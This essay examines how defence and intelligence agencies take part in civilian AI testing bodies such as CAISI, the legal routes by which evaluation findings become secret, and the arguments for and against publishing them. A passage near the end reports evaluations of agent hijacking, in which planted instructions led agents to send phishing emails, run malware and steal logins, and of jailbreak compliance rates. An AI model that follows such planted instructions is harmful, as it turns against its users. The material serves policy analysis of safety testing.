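# Military participation in civilian AI safety bodies and the secrecy of findings

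## Which bodies test AI models, and how a finding becomes secret

Since late 2023 several governments have set up civilian institutes to test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. The testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. Defence and intelligence agencies hold much of the expert knowledge about such harms, and they take part in the testing. In June 2026 US Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the American institute had orders to stop publishing its results (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). People disagree about whether military involvement leads to this kind of secrecy, and about how much the secrecy harms the science of AI safety.

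### From a task to a finding

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, also lists expert assessments and human uplift studies. In an expert assessment, specialists judge whether a model works at a professional level. A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had.

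CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) includes results from a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench. CAISI is the US government's civilian AI testing body, and GLM-5.2 is a Chinese "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. ExploitBench consists of 41 recent security flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it can work out what went wrong. It then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen "flags" mark how far the attack gets, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

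One percentage on one benchmark is not yet a finding about hacking ability in general. To get there, CAISI pooled several cyber benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from the scoring of school exams. Each AI model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

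A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and the odds rise the more its capability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI fits this formula to the table of results to get a single number for each model, which it can compare with the numbers for older models. Its written finding, based on these numbers, was that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 was roughly level with an Anthropic model four months older and well behind the best closed American models.

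A test like this has a method, scores, transcripts (the record of what the model wrote and did) and a conclusion. CAISI published the scores, the conclusion and most of the method, but its 21-page report contains no transcripts. It also kept some question sets private, including 30 malicious hacking requests and a collection of sensitive biological questions, but published the models' results on them. So a testing body can withhold part of a finding as a matter of routine, even when none of it is classified.

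### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, around the time of a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Most of the documents about its work use the name CAISI.

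NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a company hand over a model or block a release. According to the mission statement on its web page, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and joint tests.

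CAISI does have access to companies' models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. This access depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives them some say over what CAISI may publish.

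For the security side of the work CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose creation NIST announced in November 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI chairs it. The founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own systems;
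- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA);
- the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Its goals, listed in a March 2026 slide deck from NIST (2026), include advancing the science of frontier models and distributing findings to partners in the government's national security community, but not publishing those findings.

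The Energy Department, which is on the list, is a civilian department, but the ten laboratories named in its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, where the United States designs its nuclear weapons. Some of the strictest secrecy rules an AI tester can encounter come from the Energy Department rather than the Pentagon.

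### What defence agencies contribute

"Defence participation" can mean anything from commenting on a draft to controlling the result. It can take the form of advice, staff, secret data or facilities, or decision-making power, and each affects secrecy differently.

Advice is the lightest form of military participation. In October 2026, NIST and CISA released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that they worked on the practices with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The centre's purpose is the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry (NSA, *Super Intelligence Security Center*). The guidance is public, although the NSA is one of the most secretive agencies in the government.

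A defence agency can also second staff to work temporarily inside the civilian body. The May 2026 company agreements allow a similar arrangement, in which evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests. Public documents seldom name such people, but the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy laboratory, named research psychologist Jessica Baweja and the head of its generative AI work, Nathan Hodas, as its representatives on TRAINS (PNNL, 2024). Sitting on a taskforce is a looser tie than a secondment. People with security clearances have signed agreements not to disclose what they learned through those clearances, and they stay bound wherever they work. These agreements limit what they can write, but do not make their uncleared colleagues' results secret.

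The connection is much stronger when tests use secret data or facilities. Each TRAINS member agreed to lend infrastructure as well as expertise, and the company agreements allow for testing in classified environments. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for an AI "test range" for national security uses. Once a test depends on secret material, the law requires the testers to protect any part of the results that would reveal it.

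The clearest case of decision-making power is in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the NSA's director determines which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST's director has a consulting role in setting up the process, through the Commerce Secretary, but neither official is on the list of those the NSA director must consult on the determination. Agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

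However, the order concerns cyber capabilities and does not place CAISI's biological or chemical testing under the NSA. It also did not create a licensing scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary review in which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

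### The routes to secrecy

Most of the ways a government finding can be kept from the public don't involve classification, although people often call any unpublished finding "classified". Different people control each one.

**Original classification** is a new decision that a piece of information is secret. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009, sets the rules. The order still applies, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system. Four conditions must all hold. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. The subject must fall within a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of important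 systems, or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The expected severity of the damage determines whether the information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

A CAISI test result can easily meet these conditions because government employees produced it, while a company's private test of its own model usually cannot. A presidential order of December 2009 gave the Commerce Secretary the authority to classify information up to the Secret level, so the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, could in principle classify a finding without involving a defence agency.

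Under **derivative classification**, anyone who copies, paraphrases or summarises classified information in a new document must carry over the old marking, without making a new judgement about damage. The same rule applies to anyone who uses a classification guide, a manual in which an authorised official has decided in advance which facts are secret. That official may have made the decision years earlier, without knowing about the model being tested. The writer needs a clearance to see the source but no authority to classify anything. If a tester puts one Secret sentence into a 40-page report, the whole report becomes Secret until someone removes the sentence, although the other paragraphs can keep their unclassified markings.

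**Restricted Data** is a separate category defined by a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has since released. Such data is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone having to classify it, hence the phrase "born secret". Only the Energy Department can remove information from the category, and it must act jointly with the Defense Department when the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons.

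**Controlled unclassified information** is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. It can include details of weaknesses in computer systems and a company's proprietary data. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance. The agency that holds the information marks it under rules that ISOO oversees. ISOO (2026) issued new guidance on those rules in September.

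**Export control** restricts where technology may go. The Commerce, State and Energy departments each run part of the system. A tester may need a licence to send controlled technical data abroad or, in some cases, to show it to a foreign colleague in the same office. The information can still circulate among Americans.

**Company confidentiality** rests on contracts, backed by law. According to NIST's March 2026 summary, CAISI's memoranda of understanding provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results" so that developers can improve their safeguards. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose, without authorisation, trade secrets they learn at work. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency about the tests. Company confidentiality probably accounts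 for much of what the public has not seen. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's list of CAISI releases shows only about half a dozen reports on named models. Most of these cover Chinese models that anyone can download and that CAISI could test without asking the developer.

**Plain non-publication** requires no legal act. A superior tells the staff not to release a report, or the staff never finish it. The order that Budd asked about would be an example if the reports about it were accurate. Anyone can still request an unpublished report under the Freedom of Information Act if it is unclassified, though agencies may withhold internal deliberations and confidential business information. An employee who disclosed it might be dismissed, but would not face the penalties for leaking classified material.

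### One tester and two question sets

Suppose a civilian tester without a clearance wants to know whether a new model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The tester starts with a public set of graduate-level physics questions. Scientists at a nuclear weapons laboratory then offer a second set, which contains Restricted Data because they wrote it from their knowledge of real designs.

| Output | Public set | Weapons laboratory's set |
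|---|---|---|
| Score | Open | Total possibly open after review; question-by-question results secret |
| Transcript | Open, barring an unusual answer | Secret |
| Method | Open | General set-up open; questions, answer key and grading rules secret |
| Conclusion | Open | General wording possibly open after review; technical detail secret |

The public set contains no secret information, so the outputs don't inherit any secrecy from it. They can still be withheld for other reasons. If the model is unreleased, the developer's agreement may require the score to be kept confidential. An official with classification authority might classify the conclusion itself because disclosing it would damage national security. The "unusual answer" might also contain Restricted Data if the model produced real weapons design information in reply to an innocent question, even though neither the tester nor the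 model had access to any secret. The Energy Department has long held that the Act covers information that private people work out for themselves, but the courts have never finally settled the point. The best-known case, against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, ended when the government dropped it.

Uncleared testers may not read the laboratory's questions, so cleared staff have to run the model on an approved system and report back. The transcript is secret because it repeats the questions. Deleting the questions would not make the graded transcript safe to release. A model trained on the public internet might guess a design value correctly. The guess alone proves little, but marking it "correct" confirms the value to anyone who reads the grading. The question-by-question scores are sensitive for the same reason.

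The total score is harder to judge. "The model answered 58% correctly" contains no design information, so an Energy Department reviewer might well clear it. The reviewer might also hesitate, since a would-be bomb-maker could learn from a high score that a freely downloadable model was worth consulting. But that argument about damage belongs to original classification, and the total would not be secret merely because the questions were. The wording of the conclusion also matters. A reviewer could probably release a statement that the model gave little help beyond published sources, but not an account of which design problem it solved.

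The laboratory's authorship of the question set does not by itself make the outputs secret. If the same scientists had written every question from open textbooks, the uncleared tester could have run the set in an ordinary office, and the outputs would have had the same legal status as those from the public set. The one exception is that Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something secret that no single item does, and a list of exactly which textbook facts weapons designers consider important might qualify. Even if the set were unclassified, the testers might keep the questions private to stop developers from training models on them.

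## The case for keeping dangerous-capability findings inside government

US officials who favour secrecy have mostly given partial explanations for it, while scholars have set out the underlying reasoning more fully. The order that CAISI stop publishing came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that when the White House later kept its framework for testing advanced models private, defenders of the decision cited national security and ongoing changes to the document.

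In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types he listed apply to AI test reports. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A transcript in which a model writes a working attack program would also count. An *idea hazard* can arise without specifics, because a capable person may need only to learn that something is possible. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent possibility, even one already publicly known. An *enemy hazard* is the general danger that information will strengthen an adversary. Bostrom set out only to catalogue these harms. He did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so the case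 for secrecy needs further premises about AI testing.

### Guidance for attackers

The most direct argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers can use the tested model, or one like it.
2. A detailed report shows them which model suits their purpose and how to get the dangerous ability out of it.
3. Many attackers could not work this out alone, or could do so only slowly.
4. The same details help defenders less than they help attackers.
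5. So testers should withhold those details.

One argument for secrecy is that the methods used to find a dangerous capability could also help someone misuse it. Testers rarely see a model's full ability by simply asking it a question, so they try different prompts, give it tools and sometimes train it further, a process called elicitation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on such testing, warns that elicitation techniques could help a bad actor who has a similar model, especially if the techniques took creativity or expert knowledge to find. Someone could also train a model on the test questions to make it better at the tasks that worried the testers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive, although it treats some research on assessing those capabilities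 as a matter of mutual interest.

Even critics of the White House's secrecy accept much of this argument. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) agrees that officials should withhold details that could help someone mount an AI-powered cyberattack, but thinks targeted restrictions would be enough. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told The Daily Signal that there "may be good reasons to classify the benchmark", but none to hide how the programme works.

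The argument for secrecy applies to prompts, question sets, elicitation methods and any transcript that contains a usable answer. Testers can still publish other parts of the report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive material that isn't central to the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, advises developers to give the omitted details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and to include that party's statement in the public report.

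The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A company can't block a technique it doesn't know about. Testers can tell that company privately, but they may not know every other developer or researcher who needs the information. Biologists disagreed over the same comparison of benefits when they debated the bird flu papers.

Published scores can help an adversary, although they seem much safer than prompts because "the model captured 57% of the flags" contains no instructions. In Bostrom's account of attention, an adversary "faces a vast search task" because there are countless ways to do harm, so anything that narrows the search is useful. CAISI's published finding on GLM-5.2 narrows the search because a would-be hacker can learn from it which free model to download.

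How much that knowledge helps an attacker depends on how hard it is to find a capable model by testing. Suppose exactly one of *N* models is good enough. An attacker who tries them in random order will test (*N* + 1)/2 of them on average. A reliable published ranking cuts that to one, which saves (*N* − 1)/2 tests, or four if there are nine models. In hacking the saving is probably small, since an attacker can try each model on a known software flaw with little effort. A realistic biological test may take weeks of laboratory work, so a score alone could save months. Low scores also help attackers by showing them which models to skip.

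*Model evaluation for extreme risks* repeats the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. By that reasoning, testers may also have more reason to withhold the first evidence of a dangerous capability than later confirmations of it.

However, withholding only the alarming scores doesn't work for long. If a testing body publishes every low score and withholds every high one, readers can infer from its silence about a model that the score was high. Bostrom similarly argues that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. A body that wants to hide its high scores must therefore hide some harmless ones too, which makes the policy much broader than the original argument implied.

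### Time to repair

Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. AI has made this harder because models such as Mythos can discover thousands of unknown vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Anthropic delayed Mythos's public release and gave a preview version to 150 key cyber defence organisations so that they could start fixing the flaws.

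The argument has three premises: publishing a flaw would alert attackers to it, defenders can fix it if they have time, and attackers are unlikely to find it on their own before then. If all three hold, testers should keep a flaw private until someone has fixed it. Executive Order 14409 provides for a clearinghouse in which government and industry check vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Users of encryption also need time to change systems after the December 2026 cryptography findings, which are the background to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

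The case for secrecy applies to transcripts and descriptions of flaws that nobody has repaired yet. It rarely applies to a total score, and it no longer holds once the flaw is repaired. Its most questionable assumption is that attackers would not soon find the flaw themselves. As models improve, an attacker with a comparable model may find it within months or weeks, and secrecy then mainly delays the defenders who were never told.

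Some findings also reveal dangers that can't be fixed. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. No software update will protect people from a new pathogen either. Governments could still use a delay to stockpile vaccines or warn hospitals, but they would need a rule other than "until it is fixed" for deciding when to publish.

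### Secrets inside the test

A test can also reveal what the testers already knew. The weapons laboratory's question set is one example, and intelligence agencies have others. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports, citing current and former officials, that the NSA has been using a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to test its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. To grade the foreign part of the test, the agency would need to know some real weaknesses in those networks. If it published the tasks, the four governments could repair the flaws and might work out how the NSA had found them.

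The premises are that the test draws on secret knowledge, that a reader could infer that knowledge from the output, and that losing the secret would do more harm than publication would do good. They support withholding the tasks, the transcripts and the task-by-task scores. They can even support hiding the existence of a test, since if people learned that the NSA had built one around a particular make of router, owners of those routers would inspect them.

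A partial disclosure can also mislead. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One (2026), a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-teaming exercise, a simulated attack to test the security of internal networks. Supporters of secrecy can cite the episode as a reason to release nothing, but it is at least as good a reason to release a careful summary, because the public heard the alarming conclusion without the method that would have explained it.

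The premise most open to challenge is that the test needs secret knowledge. Testers can often measure hacking ability with flaws that are already public, as ExploitBench does. Where an open test would work equally well, the secrecy results from the testers' choice of materials.

Government may also want to keep an advantage for itself. A commentary in Semafor argues that the real use of the White House framework is to give the government a head start, which could help offensive as well as defensive cyber work and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway". In Bostrom's terms this is protection against an enemy hazard, but it conflicts with the repair-time argument, because an agency that hopes to exploit a flaw has a reason not to tell the company that could fix it. The US government decides such cases through a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the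 NSA takes part and has an interest in both exploiting flaws and getting them fixed.

### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

Intelligence lawyers call the next argument the mosaic theory. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed the CIA to withhold the names of institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, its secret research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court accepted that a knowledgeable observer could use an institution's name to deduce who the researchers were, even though the name alone doesn't identify anyone.

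AI findings could combine in a similar way. One report might find that an open-weight model plans long laboratory projects well but refuses dangerous requests. A second might describe a cheap way to remove refusals from models of that family, and a third might find that a different model is good at spotting mistakes in experiments. A reviewer might reasonably clear each report on its own, but someone who read all three would have the outline of a working system for dangerous laboratory projects.

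The argument rests on three assumptions: adversaries collect and combine reports, some combinations are dangerous when the parts are not, and reviewers can't reliably foresee which. The third is somewhat plausible, because even 40 findings make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, too many for any reviewer to study.

But if any harmless fact might complete a dangerous combination, the argument could justify withholding scores, test dates, model versions and even the existence of tests, regardless of what they reveal. The compilation rule in Executive Order 13526 is narrower. An official has a much stronger case for secrecy when they can name the dangerous combination than when they merely say there might be one. Secrecy also covers only the government's information, while companies and universities continue to publish theirs.

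### Trust between companies and agencies

The argument from trust is that CAISI depends on the goodwill of developers, who will share unreleased models and frank technical details only if they expect confidentiality. Without that material, the government's tests would be worse. The government may therefore learn more by promising secrecy than by promising publication, though fewer people will have access to what it learns.

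Developers ask for promises of confidentiality. One company's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers to share evaluation results with governments subject to "adequate confidentiality and security measures". Executive Order 14409 allows for confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms when companies provide models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, officials are to hold the models in high-security environments and log access in detail under the resulting framework. Competition is part of the reason developers want confidentiality. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* notes that pre-release results could alert rivals to a coming product, and that the rivals might then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety.

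An intelligence service that shares information often keeps the right to decide who else may see it. A civilian body that published such information without permission would probably receive less of it in the future.

On this argument, a testing body should withhold whatever the supplier gave in confidence. That might be a score, a description of the model's design or, before release, the fact that a test took place, which would reveal that the model exists. The body could disclose much of this once the product is on sale.

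It is doubtful that developers would refuse to take part in evaluations unless the findings were kept secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that letting a developer block publication may make it easier for the developer to take part, but would also let it suppress adverse findings. The paper also cites a case in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. METR left out some supporting context and didn't mark every omission, so the companies' cooperation still came with some loss of transparency. Other developers might not agree to the same terms, but the example shows that a veto isn't always necessary.

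Keeping material secret from the public doesn't guarantee that it is safe. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A developer deciding whether to trust the government with this information has to consider the risk of theft as well as publication.

### The argument from competence

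Some tests need people, data and computers that civilian bodies don't have. An uncleared team that asks a model to design a nuclear weapon can't tell whether the answer is right, because the correct answer is secret. The team might mistake fluent nonsense for a dangerous ability, or miss a real one. Only an organisation with cleared specialists and approved computers can grade the answer properly, so a testing body that excluded defence agencies and weapons laboratories would produce weaker findings.

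Politicians in both parties accept a version of this argument. Budd, a Republican who objected to the halt in publication, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and asked that CAISI and the NSA work together. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said the agency wants "access to all the models".

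The competence argument is a reason for defence participation, but by itself it doesn't require withholding any part of a report. It supports secrecy only when the experts bring secret material with them, and what has to stay private then depends on the source-protection argument. In his letter, Budd treated participation and secrecy as separate questions, asking for both the NSA's involvement and publication "to the extent possible".

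The claim that *only* defence agencies can do the work is very plausible for nuclear weapons design, where the law restricts the knowledge itself, but less so for hacking, where companies and universities employ many experts and CAISI has run demanding tests on public flaws. Outsiders also have no easy way to check how good the secret tests are. The NSA's director both helps to set the threshold for "covered frontier models" and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises this arrangement for its lack of outside validation. Christopher Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, complained in Breaking Defense of a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The agency may well be the best judge of a model's hacking ability, but a developer that doubts a judgement has no published method to examine.

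## The case for publishing evaluation findings

People other than developers also have reason to examine the government's tests. Critics of the June 2026 halt in publication include Budd, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna, libertarian policy analysts and AI researchers. Few of them want everything released. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED) for the NAAIMES network, recommends openness by default, except for dangerous details and some test questions. The dispute is therefore mostly about scores, general methods, stated limitations and conclusions.

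### Errors that outsiders can find

Scientists publish their methods so that other people, including their rivals, can look for mistakes. Applied to AI testing, the reasoning is:

1. A test result can be wrong, or can mean less than it seems to.
2. The people who ran the test will miss some of its faults.
3. Outsiders would catch some of those faults, but only in work they can read.
4. Governments and companies make costly decisions based on the results.
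5. So testers should publish enough for outsiders to check their work.

ISED gives several examples of how results can mislead. Testers often use a second AI model to grade the first, and if the grader misclassifies refusals, it can bias every score in the same direction. A difference between scores can also be due to chance. A model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a competitor's score of 87% doesn't show that the competitor is better, and a reader told only which model scored higher can't know that.

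UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives readers enough detail to do such a check. The two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. In one of ten attempts, it completed the full 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With so few attempts, a standard calculation puts the true success rate between about 2% and 40%. The institutes also acknowledged that their network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

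This report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI's assessment gave it 21.4%. Different settings or scoring rules could explain the gap, but outsiders can ask about it only because both scores are public.

Outsiders have also tested the claims about Anthropic's Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the open-source project Curl, said Mythos had found one low-severity bug in Curl's code and raised several false alarms, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

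A government could instead ask reviewers with security clearances to check its work in secret. They would probably catch many grading and statistical errors. But the government has to choose them in advance, and it can't always predict who will spot a problem. Stenberg could judge the Curl results because he knew the code, but an agency would have had little reason to give him a clearance.

### A baseline that companies don't control

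Without public results from an independent tester, people have to rely largely on what companies say about their own models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares AI with cars, toys and medicines, whose makers can't simply certify their own products as safe. Government institutes also test models, so the paper overstates its case when it says that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or vendors they select. But the public can use the institutes' tests only if it sees the results.

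CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, showed how far a company's account can differ from an independent one. DeepSeek reported that the model matched American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI, using different tests, found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private CAISI test of moving software from one programming language to another, and 32% to 71% on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

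The public record on American models depends more on the companies. OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Readers of those documents get the developer's account of the government's findings. Private evaluators can fill part of this gap, but they often lack the access that companies give to governments.

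### Defenders who get no private briefing

Officials can share findings privately only with organisations they know need them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes early access to Mythos as limited to a few major technology companies. Even the 150 organisations Breaking Defense counted are a tiny fraction of those hackers might attack. Only companies participating in the White House's testing framework get the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access to models.

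Small hospitals, water utilities and the governments of small countries are unlikely to be on such lists. They could protect themselves better if they knew what attackers can now do, but there are far too many of them to brief one by one, so publication is the practical way to reach them.

A report is more useful to defenders if it gives them time to prepare. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model publicly downloadable. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended" business systems on its own if directed to and given initial network access. Four days is enough time to install overdue software updates, though not to replace an old network. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment a month after that model's release, too late to give defenders advance warning.

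Published trends also help with longer-term planning. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI models' hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Capabilities would grow slightly less than threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. A utility that had planned to replace vulnerable equipment over five years might reasonably decide to replace it sooner.

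Few hospital managers will read a technical evaluation, but their security suppliers may. The security company Airbus Protect (2026) discussed UK AISI's test of Mythos in a public briefing and treated the results as a warning.

Governments can also warn people without publishing the evidence. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called for action on faster and more sophisticated AI-assisted attacks. General warnings like this reach everyone and reveal nothing sensitive, but they do less than the evidence would to help defenders decide which threat to deal with first or judge how confident the agencies are.

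### Attackers who can run their own tests

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets the Five Eyes call to action as a sign that the agencies no longer think they can keep powerful AI hacking tools out of malicious hands. If so, withholding scores may harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker who has a model can test it on a target, but most hospitals don't have the staff to attack their own networks with every new model. Secrecy then delays the attacker somewhat and leaves the hospital without the information.

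This argument works best for open-weight models. People who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, as CAISI pointed out about GLM-5.2. UK AISI published results on how far these models trail the best closed models at hacking, and Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the gap had shrunk during the year.

The argument that attackers could discover the findings themselves is weaker for closed models. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on, so an ordinary attacker can't repeat the test. The argument hardly applies to an unreleased model, unless someone has stolen it. It is also weaker in biology, where attackers can't test a model as quickly.

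### Reports on Chinese models

Budd argued that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek help researchers, developers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He cited NIST's September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which contains findings that a buyer could use. For example, it covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

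A company choosing a model to handle its email could use these figures immediately, but Budd offered no evidence that the reports had changed anyone's choice.

A government that reports mainly on a rival country's products may also appear to be promoting its own. Lutnick said of the 2025 report that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later reports were more mixed, which makes them more credible. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

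Khanna objected in an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The 2025 report had found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to research this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

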